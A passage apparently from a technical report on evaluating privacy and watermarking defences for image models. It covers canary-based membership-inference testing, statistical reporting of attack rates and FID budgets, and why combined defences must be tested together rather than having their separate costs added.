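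This is better evidence than most defences without a guarantee have, but it covers only one adapted attack, and someone else might find a better one. The developer can also make attacks harder, with no downside, by deleting the mask and the seed after training.

### The most exposed images

Aerni and colleagues describe a deliberately absurd defence to show that average measures of privacy can hide the complete exposure of one person. Their model outputs 1 if that person's image was in the training set and 0 otherwise. Over a test set of 50,000 images, this raises the true-positive rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the model appears almost perfectly private by the usual measures.

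Real models have a milder form of the problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the images, to measure each image's risk separately. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 4% of members on average, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The images at greatest risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings.

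Nobody can train 20,000 models to test each defence, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries, which are images planted in the training set because they should be especially easy to detect:

1. Choose 500 canaries that resemble the most exposed images.
2. Train 64 models with the defence, and include each canary in a random half of them.
3. Attack each model in turn, and use the other 63 to learn how a model behaves with and without each canary.
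4. Report the true-positive rate over the canaries alone.

This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate is measured from 16 false alarms. The true-positive rate depends a good deal on the choice of canaries. The 500 most exposed real images gave only 63%, because the risk drops quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images came close to the 99.9%.

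The canaries must also differ from each other. If many of them show boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and none of them stands out.

Aerni and colleagues used canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, and measured about ten times as much leakage from the five classifier defences as earlier evaluations had. Two of the five resemble defences for generators. SELENA has a student model learn each image only from teachers that did not train on it, as DistillMD does. The other trains the student only on synthetic images, as privacy distillation does. The failures on classifiers are a good reason to test the generator versions on canaries too, though they don't prove that those versions fail.

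Mislabelled images are useless as canaries if the generator takes no labels. For a text-to-image model, pictures with the wrong captions can replace them. For a hospital's model without prompts, unusual scans are probably the best choice. The developer should plant canaries only in test models and train the released model without them.

The main obstacle is computing time. Guo and colleagues' short CIFAR-10 run took 4,064 seconds with freezing, so 64 such runs would take 72 hours on one graphics card. That is feasible for a small model or a brief fine-tuning but not for training a large generator from scratch. Developers of large generators can at least report attack success separately for rare groups of images.

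### Repeated runs, time and failures

The true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) can be very unstable. Do and Alabi gave one older attack 30 queries per image instead of 10 on ImageNet, which should have helped it, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. A developer who compared single runs could easily mistake such a swing for the effect of a defence.

Repeated runs also help to show that a defence stays within the quality budget. The developer should test whether the rise in average FID is reliably below the budget. People often take the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that the defence doesn't reduce quality, but with few runs even a large difference may not be significant. Suppose five undefended and five defended runs give an average rise of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. The upper 95% limit is about 1.0 + 1.86 × 0.3, or 1.6, which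 is within a budget of 2. With a standard error of 0.6, the limit is 2.1, so the developer can't conclude that the rise is within the budget.

The curve should also show how many runs failed at each setting. The reported time should include the failed runs, the search for good settings and any extra models, such as teachers.

### Pairs that help and pairs that conflict

A hospital may want both private training and a watermark, and an image seller may want both noise on its images and a watermark. *Amulet* (2025) presents a software library for testing how defences affect risks they don't target. It distinguishes a conflict between two defences from a single defence's side effect on another risk, such as when adversarial training makes a model leak more about its training data. It cites earlier work by Duddu and co-authors that identified overfitting and memorisation as key causes of such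 interactions. *SoK* (2023), a review that links defences to risks outside their purpose, tested some of the predicted interactions and left others for later research.

The most detailed evidence on conflicts between defences comes from Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*. They trained over 1,000 image classifiers and repeated each pair of defences ten times. They counted a pair as conflicting if accuracy or either protection fell by more than a set amount compared with using one defence alone. The limit was 10 percentage points for accuracy and 30 for the watermark.

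One pair of defences that Szyller and Asokan tested was DP-SGD at ε = 3 and a watermark made of 100 unrelated images with chosen labels. The owner proves theft by showing that a suspect model gives those labels. The model has to memorise the 100 images, and DP-SGD limits how much it can learn from any one of them. As expected, the watermark became much weaker on all three datasets, although the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed. Szyller and Asokan looked for settings at which both defences worked well enough and found none. Redesigning the ownership check so that it didn't depend on what DP-SGD affects resolved the conflict, but a similar redesign didn't help with adversarial training.

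The table puts these findings beside results from generators.

| Pair | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD and a memorised watermark | Classifiers | Conflict: the watermark weakened sharply |
| Adversarial training and membership privacy | Classifiers | Side effect: leakage can rise |
| Blur and adversarial training | StarGAN face editor | Help each other: ten-step attacks succeeded 37% of the time, against 88–89% with either alone |
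| Memorisation-aware training and image augmentation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Help slightly: the AUC of Noise as a Probe was 0.867, against 0.877 and 0.905 with either alone |
| Gaussian noise and Stable Signature | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Conflict: the detector found 49% of marked images |

The conflict between DP-SGD and watermarks probably matters less for generators. Tree-Ring puts its mark in the starting noise, so the model doesn't have to learn it. Stable Signature fine-tunes only the decoder after the main training, which preserves the privacy guarantee if the developer uses public pictures. Marks in the training images are harder to combine with DP-SGD. Private training can still learn a mark as a common pattern if every image carries it, but will tend to suppress a mark that only a few images carry, as it did with the 100 images in the classifiers.

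Compression and noise on the server threaten a mark more directly, because they act on every image before anyone tries to copy the model. Even a mark designed to survive compression, such as Stable Signature, is harder to detect after further edits. A company should therefore measure detection on images that have been through its own processing and then through the edits an attacker might add. If it adds the mark to finished images, it can compress them before marking them.

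Some pairs of defences change the same part of the system. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling and Gaussian Shading both determine the starting noise, so a server can't simply run one after the other. RAPID and Stable Signature both fine-tune the decoder, and whichever is applied second may weaken the first. These predictions are based on how the methods work and need testing.

The same applies to adversarial training in generators. Lee and colleagues did not measure membership leakage from their hardened encoder. A hospital that hardens an encoder on its own scans should run membership tests before and after that training.

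To test a pair of defences, the developer needs four models: one with neither defence, one with each alone and one with both. The developer should run every attack on all four, including attacks that neither defence is meant to stop. Testing three defences this way requires eight models, or 40 training runs with five seeds per model.

### Why separate costs don't add up

Adding the effects of defences measured separately is not a reliable substitute for testing a model that combines them. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the undefended model had an FID of 18.2, which weight decay raised by 9.0 and Cutout by 10.9. Adding both increases predicts an FID of 38.1 for the combination. But subtracting both reductions in GSA AUC from the original 0.858 predicts an implausible 0.336, far worse than guessing.

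FID doesn't add up because it squares differences. Take a single feature whose average is 0 in real images and 1 in the undefended model's images, with equal spreads. The FID is 1² = 1. Suppose defence A moves the average to 2, which gives an FID of 4, an increase of 3. Defence B costs 3 as well, so the sum predicts 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 for both. The actual result depends on how B changes the images:

| What B does alone | Average with A and B | FID with A and B |
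|---|---|---|
| Moves the average from 1 to 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Moves the average from 1 to −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Changes an unrelated feature | 2, plus the change in the other feature | 7 |

The sum is right only in the bottom row. It is even less reliable for real defences, because the second one acts on a model that the first has already changed. For example, weight decay and Cutout both reduce overfitting, so the second may have little overfitting left to remove but still damage the images.

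Training time can mislead in the same way. In Guo and colleagues' short runs, DP-SGD added 2,594 seconds to the undefended 1,684, and freezing added 2,380, so using both should take about 6,700 seconds, or four times the undefended run. But the freezing mask depends on how quickly a first model fits the private images. If that model trains without DP-SGD, the mask can leak information, and DP-SGD's privacy guarantee no longer holds. If it trains with DP-SGD and slows down as much as the main training does, the total is about 10,300 seconds, or six times the undefended run. The first model also uses up part of the privacy budget, so the main training needs more noise, which probably raises FID. A random mask would avoid both the extra training time and the use of the privacy budget, since it doesn't depend on the images.
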